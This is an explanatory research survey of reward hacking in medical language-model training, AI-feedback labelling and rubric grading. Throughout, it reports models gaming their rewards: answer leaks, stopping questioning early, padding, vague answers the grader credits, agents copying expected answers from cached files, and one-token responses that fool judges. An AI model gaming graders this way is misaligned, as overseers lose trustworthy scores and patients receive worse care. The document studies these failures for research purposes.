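A program can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing the chosen letter with the key, so no judge is needed. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025) address two exploits that an earlier project, Med-RLVR, had reported in this setting and that checking the letter cannot detect. The instructions ask the model to reason inside a marked block and then give its answer. In one exploit, the block contains only the answer. For example, when asked about a man with itchy, watery eyes, a model wrote in the block only that the most appropriate treatment was ketotifen eye drops, then gave the matching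 letter. In the other exploit, the model puts its reasoning outside the block.

They subtract two penalties from the reward for a correct answer:

reward = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × answer leak − 0.3 × text outside the block

The leak term converts the reasoning into a list of numbers representing its meaning, compares it with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and applies when the similarity passes a threshold. The last term applies when too many words come before the reasoning block.

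The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions from US medical licensing exams, then tested them on 200 more and on 200 health questions from a different benchmark. A violation is an answer that triggers either penalty.

| Model | Training | Accuracy, licensing questions | Violations | Accuracy, other questions | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
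| Llama | Correctness only | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama | With penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen | None | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen | Correctness only | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen | With penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

Llama's violations on licensing questions rose from 3% to 11% when the reward counted only correctness, as expected if the model was exploiting the reward. Adding penalties cut that increase by half or slightly more. But on the unfamiliar questions, the version with penalties had the most violations of the three. With 200 questions per test, all of these differences could be due to chance, except perhaps the rise from 3% to 11%, but Qwen's improvement is too large to be chance.

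Qwen's results mostly reflect something other than reward hacking, because it broke the rules in 60% of its answers before any reinforcement learning, when it had no reward to exploit. The violation rate therefore also counts plain failures to follow instructions. The same detector determines both the penalty and the violation rate, so a model that learned to announce its answer in a phrase unlike those on the detector's list would avoid the penalty and lower its measured violation rate. Fifteen people who compared answers favoured the trained Llama over the untrained model, but they did not compare it with the version trained on correctness alone.

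### Knowing when to stop asking

In real consultations, clinicians must decide how much to find out before acting. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter medical model from Google, in three simulations: repeat prescriptions, chest or abdominal pain, and blood thinner dosing. The model requests one finding at a time and then commits to an action. Its reward is the value of that action for the patient's hidden condition, minus 0.03 for each finding requested. Because the simulations specify every probability, the researchers could calculate the best possible strategy exactly.

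Training on this reward often raised the average reward while the model asked fewer and fewer questions, and in some runs it asked only one. In one simulated emergency involving abdominal pain, the best strategy is to obtain four findings before starting emergency treatment, but the trained model made its decision after one.

If emergencies are as common as in the researchers' test set for this task (2 cases in 60) and missing one loses a full point, asking every patient three extra questions lowers the average score by 0.09 and prevents a loss of at most 0.033. Asking them only after a worrying first answer, say in one case out of ten, lowers it by 0.009 and can still prevent a loss of up to 0.033. Selective questioning is therefore the best strategy, but until a model learns to be selective, it scores higher by always stopping early. 300 training cases would include only about ten emergencies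 from which to learn.

This exploit differs from the others because the scoring rule was not flawed by its designers' own standard. They tested the models with the same formula, and the best strategy scores higher on it than the shortcut does. Training led to the easier shortcut instead, and the average score hid the worse results for a few patients.

Murphy and Saenz then tried a *dense* reward, which gives credit for individual steps as well as the outcome. After each answer, the model gains λ times the reduction in uncertainty about the patient's condition. Summed over a conversation, the intermediate values cancel:

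training reward = value of action − 0.03 × questions + λ × (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty at the end)

In the pain simulation, across three training runs, this produced better results on new cases than the outcome reward, even though the test left out the extra credit. It also avoided the collapse on high-risk cases that occurred in some outcome-only training, but the evidence for this is very weak because the test included only two high-risk cases.

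The dense reward can also be exploited. A question earns credit for narrowing down the condition even when no possible answer would change the treatment, and if λ is large enough for that credit to exceed 0.03, the model increases its net reward by asking it. In the dosing task, setting λ too high did lead to excessive questioning. A version that trained questioning and deciding separately handled emergencies best at one point in training, but it questioned low-risk patients too much and had lost its advantage by the end.

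Training on good examples before reinforcement learning offered limited protection. When the researchers started from a model that had learned from examples to ask careful questions, the outcome reward rose because the model stopped asking some of those questions, and its performance on high-risk cases got worse. When the examples included too few emergencies, reinforcement learning did not reliably make up for the shortage.

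### Judges, rules and the lessons they share

A designer can work out the easiest way to satisfy a fixed rule before training anything. For example, a rule that checks only the answer letter doesn't reward reasoning, and a rule that gives full marks for any match in a list doesn't penalize padding. The flaws of a learned judge can't be worked out this way. Nobody could have predicted GREEN's tolerance of repetition from its description, and Hein and colleagues found it by examining what the trained model wrote. The pathology reward combines a learned judge with a fixed rule, since a language model decides whether there is a match and a formula scores the match's position. The trained model exploited mainly the formula when it padded its list, and it exploited the language model's judgment when it gave vague answers.

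Whether the reward came from a judge or from rules, researchers noticed exploits by checking measures other than the total reward, such as report length, medical accuracy or results for high-risk patients alone. Developers can choose such measures in advance and track them separately from the reward. Penalties on known exploits will probably help less. A length penalty left CheXagent with a higher GREEN score but almost the same CheXbert accuracy, and format penalties made no measurable difference for Llama on unfamiliar questions. For preference training, pairs that differ only in clinical content are a better safeguard, because they remove the easier cues a model could learn instead of penalizing them one at a time.

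The models that exploited these rewards have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. Larger models might take fewer shortcuts or subtler ones. Nearly all the measurements came from automatic judges, answer keys and simulators. Clinical experts rated only a few sets of outputs, including the three X-ray cases and the 50 pathology cases, and nobody measured effects on patients.

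These experiments document reward hacking in research models. None involved a product in clinical use, so they do not show whether reward hacking has occurred in a deployed clinical system.

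## Replacing human raters with AI feedback

Hein and colleagues used automatic metrics to judge X-ray reports because radiologists would have cost too much. Developers of general assistants also replace human raters, but on a far larger scale. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), a language model compares or scores the answers, and the rest of the training pipeline stays the same. According to Lambert, developers first used AI feedback to label pairs of answers, then to evaluate models, and more recently to grade answers against written criteria.

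### Constitutional AI

The method began as a remedy for evasive answers. An earlier Anthropic assistant, trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, often answered sensitive questions with replies like "I can't answer that" because crowdworkers had rewarded evasion. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why. They also wanted people to be able to read its aims, and a list of 16 principles, which they called a constitution, is much easier to understand than tens of thousands of separate labels.

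Training has two stages. The first starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which tends to comply with harmful requests. For example, when asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. Bai and colleagues then ask it to identify what was harmful in its reply, and it writes a critique saying that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. Next they ask it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advises against hacking. They ran this cycle four times on each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a fresh model on all the revisions together with ordinary helpful answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when they revised without a critique.

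In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A *feedback model* receives the conversation, one of 16 principles for comparing answers, and the two answers, marked A and B. Under one principle, the better answer is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The label is the pair of probabilities the feedback model assigns to A and B, which worked much better than recording only its choice. Bai and colleagues combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied more than two-fifths of the labels. They then fitted one reward model to the combined data and trained the policy against it.

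When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0% or 100%. The researchers clamped them to 40–60% because the policy otherwise learned to give more extreme responses. This matters because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% label corresponds to a reward gap of 0.4 between the two responses, while a 99% label corresponds to a gap of 4.6.

Crowdworkers who compared the models in conversation found those trained with AI feedback less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But Bai and colleagues had told these crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones, and the human labels used to train the other models were collected earlier, without that instruction. The result shows that a short list of principles can replace an outdated dataset, but not whether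 AI labels would beat human labels collected under the same instructions.

### Labels from an off-the-shelf model

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI labels more directly. They used existing human preference datasets and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model with no special training for the task, label the same kind of pairs. The model read the instructions and both answers, usually wrote out its reasoning, and gave each answer a probability. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed, and the researchers averaged the results. For each task, they trained one reward model on the AI labels and another on the human labels, then trained a much smaller PaLM 2 policy against each.

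Human evaluators compared the policies with the model before reward training. For harmlessness they judged each reply separately.

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies judged harmless | 88% | 76% |
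| Same, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

The starting model's replies were harmless 64% of the time. In head-to-head comparisons, evaluators preferred the AI-trained policy's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost about six cents at GPT-4's prices at the time, less than a tenth of the cost of a human label.

The AI labels did not do worse, even though the reward models fitted to them were less accurate at predicting held-out human choices (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries, and 67.8% against 76.0% for helpfulness). The held-out choices came from the same pool of raters as the human training labels, so a model could also score higher by learning those raters' quirks. Among the AI labels, too, higher accuracy did not guarantee a better policy. A simpler labelling prompt gave a more accurate reward model (77.9%)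 but a worse policy.

The AI labeller agreed with human raters on summaries 78% of the time, and earlier work had found that people agreed with each other 73–77% of the time on that dataset. The comparison favours the labeller, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the rater had expressed high confidence.

They also tried *direct scoring*, which omits the reward model. During training, a language model assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 10 for every new answer, and the score is the average rating weighted by those probabilities. If it assigns 50% to a 7, 30% to an 8 and 20% to a 9, the score is 7.7, or 0.49 when rescaled to between −1 and 1. With the smallest PaLM 2 as judge, evaluators preferred summaries from direct scoring to those from the usual two-step method 60% of the time, or 56% after adjustment for length. Direct scoring doesn't depend on a reward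 model fitted to the starting model's answers, but any fault in the judge directly affects the policy.

### Random errors and errors in one direction

Human raters are inconsistent, and an AI labeller can apply the same standard to a million pairs. If the standard is slightly wrong, though, it is wrong in the same direction every time. Its score then has the same form as that of a biased reward model:

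AI score = true reward + w · f

where f is a feature such as length and w is the labeller's fixed preference for it.

Suppose that a short answer to the sleep question, one that asks about snoring, is truly 0.4 points better than a long list of habits. Under the Bradley–Terry model, attentive and unbiased raters would choose the short answer 60% of the time. If human raters are careless and one label in five flips at random, they choose it 56% of the time. The AI labeller doesn't make these random errors, but it adds 0.6 points to the longer answer. It therefore rates the short answer 0.2 points lower than the long one and chooses it 45% of the time. The table gives the chance that the worse answer gets a majority of the labels.

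| Number of labels | Careless human raters | Biased AI labeller |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.008% | 99.9% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% |

With more labels, the reward gap fitted to the human choices settles at 0.24 in favour of the short answer, which is the better one. The gap fitted to the AI labels settles at 0.20 in favour of the long answer. At β = 0.1, if both answers start out equally likely, the optimal policy gives the short answer 92% of the time with the human labels and 12% of the time with the AI labels.

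The example is unfair to AI labellers in one respect, because human raters share biases too. If most raters prefer length or agreement, averaging their ratings won't remove that preference. Averaging over a large pool does partly cancel individual raters' idiosyncrasies, whereas a single AI labeller's idiosyncrasies affect every label. The AI labeller's biases are, however, as easy to measure as a reward model's.

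### Measured faults of AI judges

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that language models used as judges favour longer answers, answers shown first, and answers from models similar to themselves. Position bias is the easiest of these to measure. When Lee and colleagues reversed the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 Large still picked the same position 18% of the time, and the smallest PaLM 2 did so 56% of the time. In those cases, the large model mostly picked the first position and the small one the second. These are 2023 models, and the trend with size suggests that stronger judges have less position bias. Averaging over both orders removes much of it, but does nothing about the bias towards longer answers or a familiar style, because reordering changes neither.

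A preference for related models is harder to establish. Hua and colleagues compared judges from different model families and found only mixed evidence of it.

Some AI judges accept answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten stock responses, including "Solution" and "Thought process:", on five collections of reasoning problems. The judges included GPT-4o, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and models trained specifically to verify answers. In the worst cases, a judge marked such a response correct 80% of the time. This is striking because the judges had a reference answer to compare against, which should leave less to taste than choosing between two replies. The study also reports that retrained judges mostly reject these responses, so the weakness can be fixed once it is found.

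A judge's measured agreement with people can also mislead. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted its prompt until it matched human labels exactly 80% of the time on 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched 51.9% of the time. The adjustment had overfitted, just as a policy can, so the first figure greatly overstated the judge's reliability. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a better check, using comparisons held out from training. Its reward models, trained on preference data curated jointly by people and AI systems, agreed with human judgements between 71.0% and 81.2% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored highest. The developer's test set is internal, so outsiders can't tell how hard it is.

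### Policies trained against a judge

A fault in a judge harms the policy only if the policy learns to exploit it during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies when that happens. Its policies trained on mathematics problems with an AI judge as the only reward and no KL penalty. Every ten training steps, each policy answered 100 test problems twice. An answer counted as exploitation if it fitted a known pattern and was wrong, but the judge still accepted it. The researchers measured the rise in such answers from the start of training, so that the judge's initial mistakes would not count as hacking.

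As a check, the researchers built a judge that accepted any answer written outside the box where the final result belongs. One policy began to exploit this fault at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another policy, which the researchers had not seeded with these answers, produced only five in 76,800 attempts and never learned the exploit. In the main runs, the researchers tracked 462 patterns and found 14 cases of exploitation. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy already produces occasionally, so a policy may go a whole run without exploiting a serious fault. But these runs lasted 300 steps, and a longer run, or a policy with more varied answers, would have more chances to find the fault.

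Optimisation can exploit a judge even without changing a model's weights. In the self-improving agents that *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* examines, one change to an agent's set-up raised its score by imitating the judge's phrasing. The change was permitted but meaningless. Some agents used a cruder method, finding files of cached results and copying the expected answer from them. In those cases the judge made no error, since the answer it received was correct.

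The original experiments had milder versions of the problem. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, the policy became overly harsh or added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. Lee and colleagues found that their policies, whether trained on AI or human labels, often ended summaries with unnecessary full stops and spaces. They suspected reward hacking and used a program to delete some of these symbols before evaluators saw the summaries, so the win rates in the table above are for the edited text.

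### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Pooling human and AI labels is a poor compromise. Lee and colleagues tried it on summaries and found no gain over human labels alone. In the sleep example, after 1,000 careless human labels are added to 100,000 biased AI labels, the short answer, which is the better one, still gets only 45% of the choices. People would have to supply 46% of all the labels before the pool stopped favouring the worse answer.

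A better use of human labels is to measure the AI labeller's error and subtract it. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator for an average:

estimate = λ · (average AI label on the large set) + average of (human label − λ · AI label) on the small set

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 medical answers. On a separate random sample of 100 answers, physicians accept 70% and the judge accepts 79%. With λ = 1, the estimated physician acceptance rate is 0.80 + 0.70 − 0.79 = 0.71, or 71%. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average, no matter how biased the judge is.

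The estimate's precision depends on how often the judge and the physicians disagree. If the judge wrongly accepted 12 of the 100 answers and wrongly rejected 3, the estimate is as precise as one from 146 physician labels. Choosing λ = 0.7 raises that to about 164. The 10,000 AI labels therefore add as much precision as 64 more physician labels would. Another million AI labels would add almost none, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the small sample of 100 answers.

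Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to training with a method called debiased DPO:

corrected loss = DPO loss on AI-labelled pairs − average of w · (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label) on human-labelled pairs

For the second term, the AI labeller also judges the pairs that people have labelled. The difference is zero when the AI and the person agree and −m when they disagree, where m is the reward gap that the policy implies in favour of the AI's choice. Subtracting this difference, weighted by w, adds w · m to the loss, so training lowers the implied reward of answers that the AI preferred and the person did not. The weight w corrects for the two sets of answers coming from different models. If both answers in a pair are ten times as likely under the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers as under the model that wrote the human-labelled ones, w is 100, so the human label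 for that pair is counted 100 times.

Large weights make the correction noisy. A flexible network could also memorise the disputed pairs and push m down without limit, which would lower the loss without teaching it anything general. Xia and colleagues' bounds on how far the policy falls short reflect such problems, as they depend on the labeller's bias, the accuracy of the weights and the complexity of the policies allowed. They also offer a variant that estimates human preference probabilities without the Bradley–Terry assumption, and prove that in large samples no method can get more precise estimates from the same labels. In experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, both methods beat naive mixing and came close to a model trained entirely on human labels.

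Other methods decide which human labels to collect. The procedure in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) sends experts the cases on which the AI labeller is least certain, and sets the cut-off so that the error in the finished dataset is below a chosen limit with high probability. In *Labels or Preferences?* (2026), Dong, Hou and colleagues divide a fixed budget between true labels and human preferences over AI outputs, and prove that their estimator becomes optimal as the data grow.

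All of these guarantees assume that the human labels are correct. Debiased DPO removes the difference between the AI labeller and the raters, so it would restore the raters' own preference for agreement. An overall limit on labelling errors also does not restrict their direction. If 5% of the labels are wrong and all favour the longer answer, the dataset meets a 5% limit, but training on it still introduces a bias towards length. A correction estimated on one set of answers may also fail on answers that the policy writes later.

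### Can written principles prevent sycophancy?

People who rate replies to their own messages may favour answers that praise their work, such as a poem they wrote. An AI labeller working from a written principle has no such stake, and it can be explicitly instructed to prefer answers that correct false beliefs. Developers can edit the principle if they dislike the results. When their models became too accusatory, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve, although they report this as an impression and not a measurement.

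That supports the claim that principles can steer a policy, but it is not evidence that they reduce sycophancy. The crowdworkers in *Constitutional AI* rated helpfulness and harmlessness, and an answer can do well on both while agreeing with a user's harmless mistake. Humans also still provided the helpfulness labels, so the reward model was trained on any preference those raters had for agreement.

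The wording of a principle can reintroduce the preference for agreement. "Polite and friendly" is a reasonable description of a good reply to a hostile prompt, but if a patient insists that snoring means deep sleep, the friendlier answer may be to agree. A reply can also be friendly without being sycophantic about the facts. Asked about white superiority, the over-trained model called the idea false and deeply harmful, then assured the user that it was "totally normal to wonder". The greater danger seems to be agreement itself. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with 20 chosen values, inappropriate agreement was higher when the judge rewarded values such as supportiveness than when it rewarded their opposites.

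The feedback model's own training can also bias its judgments. In the version of Constitutional AI with written reasoning, the feedback model had been trained on human preferences for helpfulness. If that training had taught it to agree with users, the same bias would have affected how it interpreted "wise" and "ethical". Drawing from 16 principles reduces the effect of one badly worded principle, but a bias in the feedback model affects how it applies all 16. Lee and colleagues' labeller had been instruction-tuned without reinforcement learning, which rules out bias from that source, but it could still have absorbed biases from its training text.

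Developers could test this before training by giving the labeller pairs of answers, one endorsing a user's false belief and the other correcting it, and counting how often it chooses each kind under each principle. Shapira and colleagues' statistic for human raters would work unchanged.

### Medical answers and the clinician's part

General models already judge medical answers. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Hua and colleagues used a Qwen model. The Qwen model accepted vague diagnoses even though it was given the correct one. An open question gives a judge much less information to check an answer against. If the judge rates orderly lists of bedtime habits as highly as lay raters do, it will choose them for every patient who might have sleep apnoea, and its labels will seem reliable because they are consistent.

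Lee and colleagues report results that favour AI labels, but write that in fields such as medicine the gold standard should be human experts trained to assign preferences under strict policies. This is a judgement about risk, which they did not test. Coyne's account of labels as evidence gives a firmer reason to prefer experts, because an AI labeller's agreement with crowdworkers on summaries is not evidence of clinical expertise. That expertise would have to be tested against clinicians' judgements or patients' outcomes. Where labels carry authority because the raters represent the public, it is hard to see how a language model could supply them.

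Clinicians are still too expensive to label every comparison. Even the modestly paid ClinAlign physicians cost about 36 times as much per question as Lee and colleagues' figure for an AI label. With the correction methods, a model could label everything while clinicians label a sample large enough to estimate the model's bias. If the target is what most physicians would say, that sample has to be larger than the example with 100 answers implies, because physicians often disagree.

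Which answers clinicians review matters as much as how many. Some should come from the current policy, since a bias measured on the starting model's answers may have grown during training. Some should also be cases on which the AI labeller was confident. Sending experts only the uncertain cases is efficient if the labeller's confidence reflects its accuracy, but a labeller that overlooks apnoea will confidently prefer the list of habits.

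## Written criteria as the reward in medicine

Clinicians can't review every answer, but they can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good answer to a question should meet. HealthBench uses rubrics to test medical models, and developers now also use them to train models. Gunjal and colleagues described an early version of this training method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). A *grader*, usually a language model, marks each criterion as met or not met for each answer, and a formula turns the marks into a reward.

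### From four criteria to one number

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion a weight and calculate

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

which always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a man writes that he sleeps badly, snores and wakes exhausted, and asks what he can do. Answer A gives good advice about bedtime habits and recommends a check for sleep apnoea, but suggests a nightly sedative in the meantime. Some sedatives make apnoea worse. Answer B says little about habits, recommends the check and warns him off sedatives until he has had it.

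| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists at least three habits that help sleep | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Explains why each habit helps | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends a check for sleep apnoea | 2 | Met | Met |
| Safety: suggests no sedative before the check | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The unsafe answer scores higher, so if both answers start out equally likely, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the unsafe one 88% of the time. A safety weight above 5 would reverse the result, but a rubric with more criteria about habits would need a higher weight. Under a *veto*, any answer that fails the safety criterion ranks below any answer that passes it, regardless of the weights.

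### ProMedical's safety veto

*ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts criteria into three groups. Proficiency criteria cover accuracy and completeness, and their weights add up to 1. Excellence criteria, such as empathy, add a bonus. Safety criteria describe serious faults, such as toxic advice. Between two answers, the one with fewer safety violations ranks higher. Proficiency matters only if the answers tie on safety, and excellence only if they also tie on proficiency.

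Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so Geng and colleagues use

reward = min(proficiency + α · bonuses, 1 + m) − λ · violations

The small margin m leaves room for bonuses when proficiency is already perfect, and λ is at least 1 + m. If m = 0.2, λ = 1.2, and the first three criteria in the table are the proficiency criteria, answer A scores 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the safe answer, B, scores higher at 0.29.

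The veto is weaker in training than in a single comparison, because training maximises the average reward. Suppose a style of answering raises proficiency by 0.2 on every prompt but causes a violation in 5% of answers. The violations lower the average reward by only 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06, so the riskier style still earns more reward overall. Geng and colleagues train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers in a group suggest the sedative, the penalty lowers every score equally and doesn't affect which answers are reinforced.

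The scores come from reward models with 8 billion parameters, trained to judge an answer on one criterion at a time. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the criteria for about 50,000 prompts. Physicians corrected the criteria in batches of 500, and the corrected criteria became examples for the next batch. GPT-4.1 then judged which answers met each criterion. For the test, physicians labelled answers to 795 further prompts. In the table, overall accuracy is how often a model ranks two answers correctly under the full hierarchy, and the other columns give accuracy on pairs that differ on one kind of criterion.

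| Model | Overall | Safety pairs | Proficiency pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMedical reward model, Qwen3 8B | 86.55% | 87.39% | 90.26% |
| ProMedical reward model, Llama 3 8B | 85.40% | 86.10% | 89.65% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.55% | 80.00% | 90.84% |
| GPT-5 | 76.42% | 77.39% | 92.06% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.80% | 65.65% | 91.20% |
| PairRM, a general reward model, 8B | 58.95% | 60.43% | 79.39% |

The large general models judge proficiency as well as the specialised reward models and fall behind only on safety. An appendix to the paper gives 77.39% as the Qwen3 reward model's veto accuracy, but the main results give that figure as GPT-5's score. The ten-point gap between the two models amounts to 23 of 230 safety pairs. The specialised models also had an advantage because Geng and colleagues wrote the test criteria by the same procedure as the training criteria.

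The best argument for the veto is what happened when Geng and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary weighted penalty. The policy wrote excessively long answers that earned enough reward on other criteria to outweigh the penalty, much as answer A does. They report that safety compliance fell from 90.26% to 82.65%, but the main results list 90.26% as the reward model's proficiency score, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

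Their main result for a trained policy is also hard to interpret. They report that training improved Qwen3-8B by 22.3% overall and 21.7% on safety, but these figures almost exactly match the gaps between the reward model and an untrained Qwen3-8B in judging answers, which is a different skill from writing them.

### Criteria revised by physicians

A veto covers only the harms that somebody has written down. For ClinAlign, Lyu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 each question, the two answers and the physicians' majority choice, and had it draft 7 to 20 criteria. One physician then flagged criteria that were wrong, unclear or missing, and a second checked the changes. The rubric went through another round unless both approved. About 75% of the rubrics needed one round, 15% two and 9% three.

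Because this is expensive, Lyu and colleagues condensed recurring criteria into 119 general principles, which physicians helped refine. The principles are organised by the urgency of the case, the kind of uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. One principle is that when only an examination or test could settle a serious question, the model should state its limits, avoid a definite diagnosis and suggest a concrete, low-risk next step. For a new question, GPT-5.1 selects the relevant principles and turns them into specific criteria without a physician's help. Lyu and colleagues used this method to add 16,872 questions.

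They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each kind of rubric, using the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as grader. LLMEval-Med is a separate medical benchmark.

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all | LLMEval-Med, reasoning | LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
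| Revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| From principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| From principles, more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

On the hard questions, the draft criteria produced a gain of 16.0 points, compared with 17.7 for the criteria physicians had revised. Revision helped more on HealthBench as a whole and on reasoning, but the safety score was lower with revised criteria than with drafts. This comparison understates the physicians' contribution, because the drafts already relied on their choice between the two answers. With the larger set of questions, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 15.0 to 33.4 on the hard questions, slightly above OpenAI's o3 at 31.6.

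Lyu and colleagues credit the physicians' revisions with reducing reward hacking caused by vague criteria, but these scores don't measure hacking. HealthBench grades by rubric, so a model that had only learned to satisfy checklists would score well too. But with the physicians' criteria, the small model also improved on a general benchmark, rising from 15.0 to 39.7 on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.

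### How far to trust the grader

According to Borgohain and Mariathas, GPT-4.1, the grader for HealthBench, has a *macro F1* of 0.709 when compared with physicians. F1 measures agreement on one kind of mark:

F1 = 2 × marks on which both agree / (grader's marks + physicians' marks)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader that marks every criterion as met scores low. Physicians mark 77% of the HealthBench criteria as met, so such a grader would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

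If GPT-4.1 passed 77 of 100 criteria, as physicians do, a score of 0.709 would mean that its grades differed from theirs on about 21, and that it passed roughly 10 of the 23 criteria physicians marked as not met. A much higher score may be out of reach, because physicians agree with one another about as often as they agree with the model. But a grader as reliable as a physician can still be riskier as a reward, because it repeats its mistakes and the policy has thousands of attempts to find them.

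In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested graders on Chinese medical cases with 30 criteria each. Two groups of physicians and several graders marked answers to 250 cases, and each group or grader made 82,500 decisions.

| Grader | Macro F1, first physician group | Macro F1, second physician group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' marks | 0.844 | 0.808 |

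The two physician groups had an average macro F1 of 0.772 with each other, so the general graders again came close to human agreement. But GPT-5.1 was much stricter, marking 36.9% of criteria as met, while the physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. The small model trained on physicians' marks did best. Zheng and colleagues split the data by model, so it was tested on answers from models absent from its training data, but it may have seen some of the same criteria during training.

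GPT-5.1's strictness made little difference to the ranking of finished models, since it and the trained grader agreed on four of the top five. The direction of a grader's errors matters more in training. If a grader rejects content that physicians consider implied, the policy learns to spell it out, which makes answers longer, whereas a grader that accepts missing content allows the policy to earn the reward without including that content.

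### Exploiting the grader

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, three of whom also co-wrote *Rubrics as Rewards*, measured this second kind of error during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 12,519 medical prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers, but its grades did not influence the training.

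At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria the policy had just begun to earn credit for and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. They call this the *exploitation rate*.

| | GPT-4o-mini as grader | GPT-OSS-120B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Exploitation rate | Rises from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
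| HealthBench score before training | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Highest HealthBench score | 0.293 | 0.319 |
| HealthBench score after 450 steps | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weaker grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's marks levelled off. By the end, nearly two-thirds of the newly earned credit was for criteria that the whole panel considered unmet. The HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. Exploitation rose similarly in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem is not limited to small models. ClinAlign's runs usually ended within 20 steps, which may have been too few for such exploits to develop.

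Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from these runs and two similar ones on scientific questions. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each error, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, sorted the explanations into three main types:

- In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. An answer that asked about snoring might get credit for "asks about snoring and pauses in breathing".
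- In 35%, the grader credited something that the answer never stated. A warning about sedatives might get credit for explaining why they are dangerous.
- In 29%, the answer was merely close to the topic. "See a doctor" might get credit for recommending a sleep study.

The stronger grader made about one-seventh as many errors, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. A developer could therefore prevent many errors with either grader by splitting compound criteria and asking for exact statements.

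### Exploiting the rubric

Even a perfect grader would miss a harm that no criterion covers. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by asking the panel of judges to compare the policy trained with the stronger grader to the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

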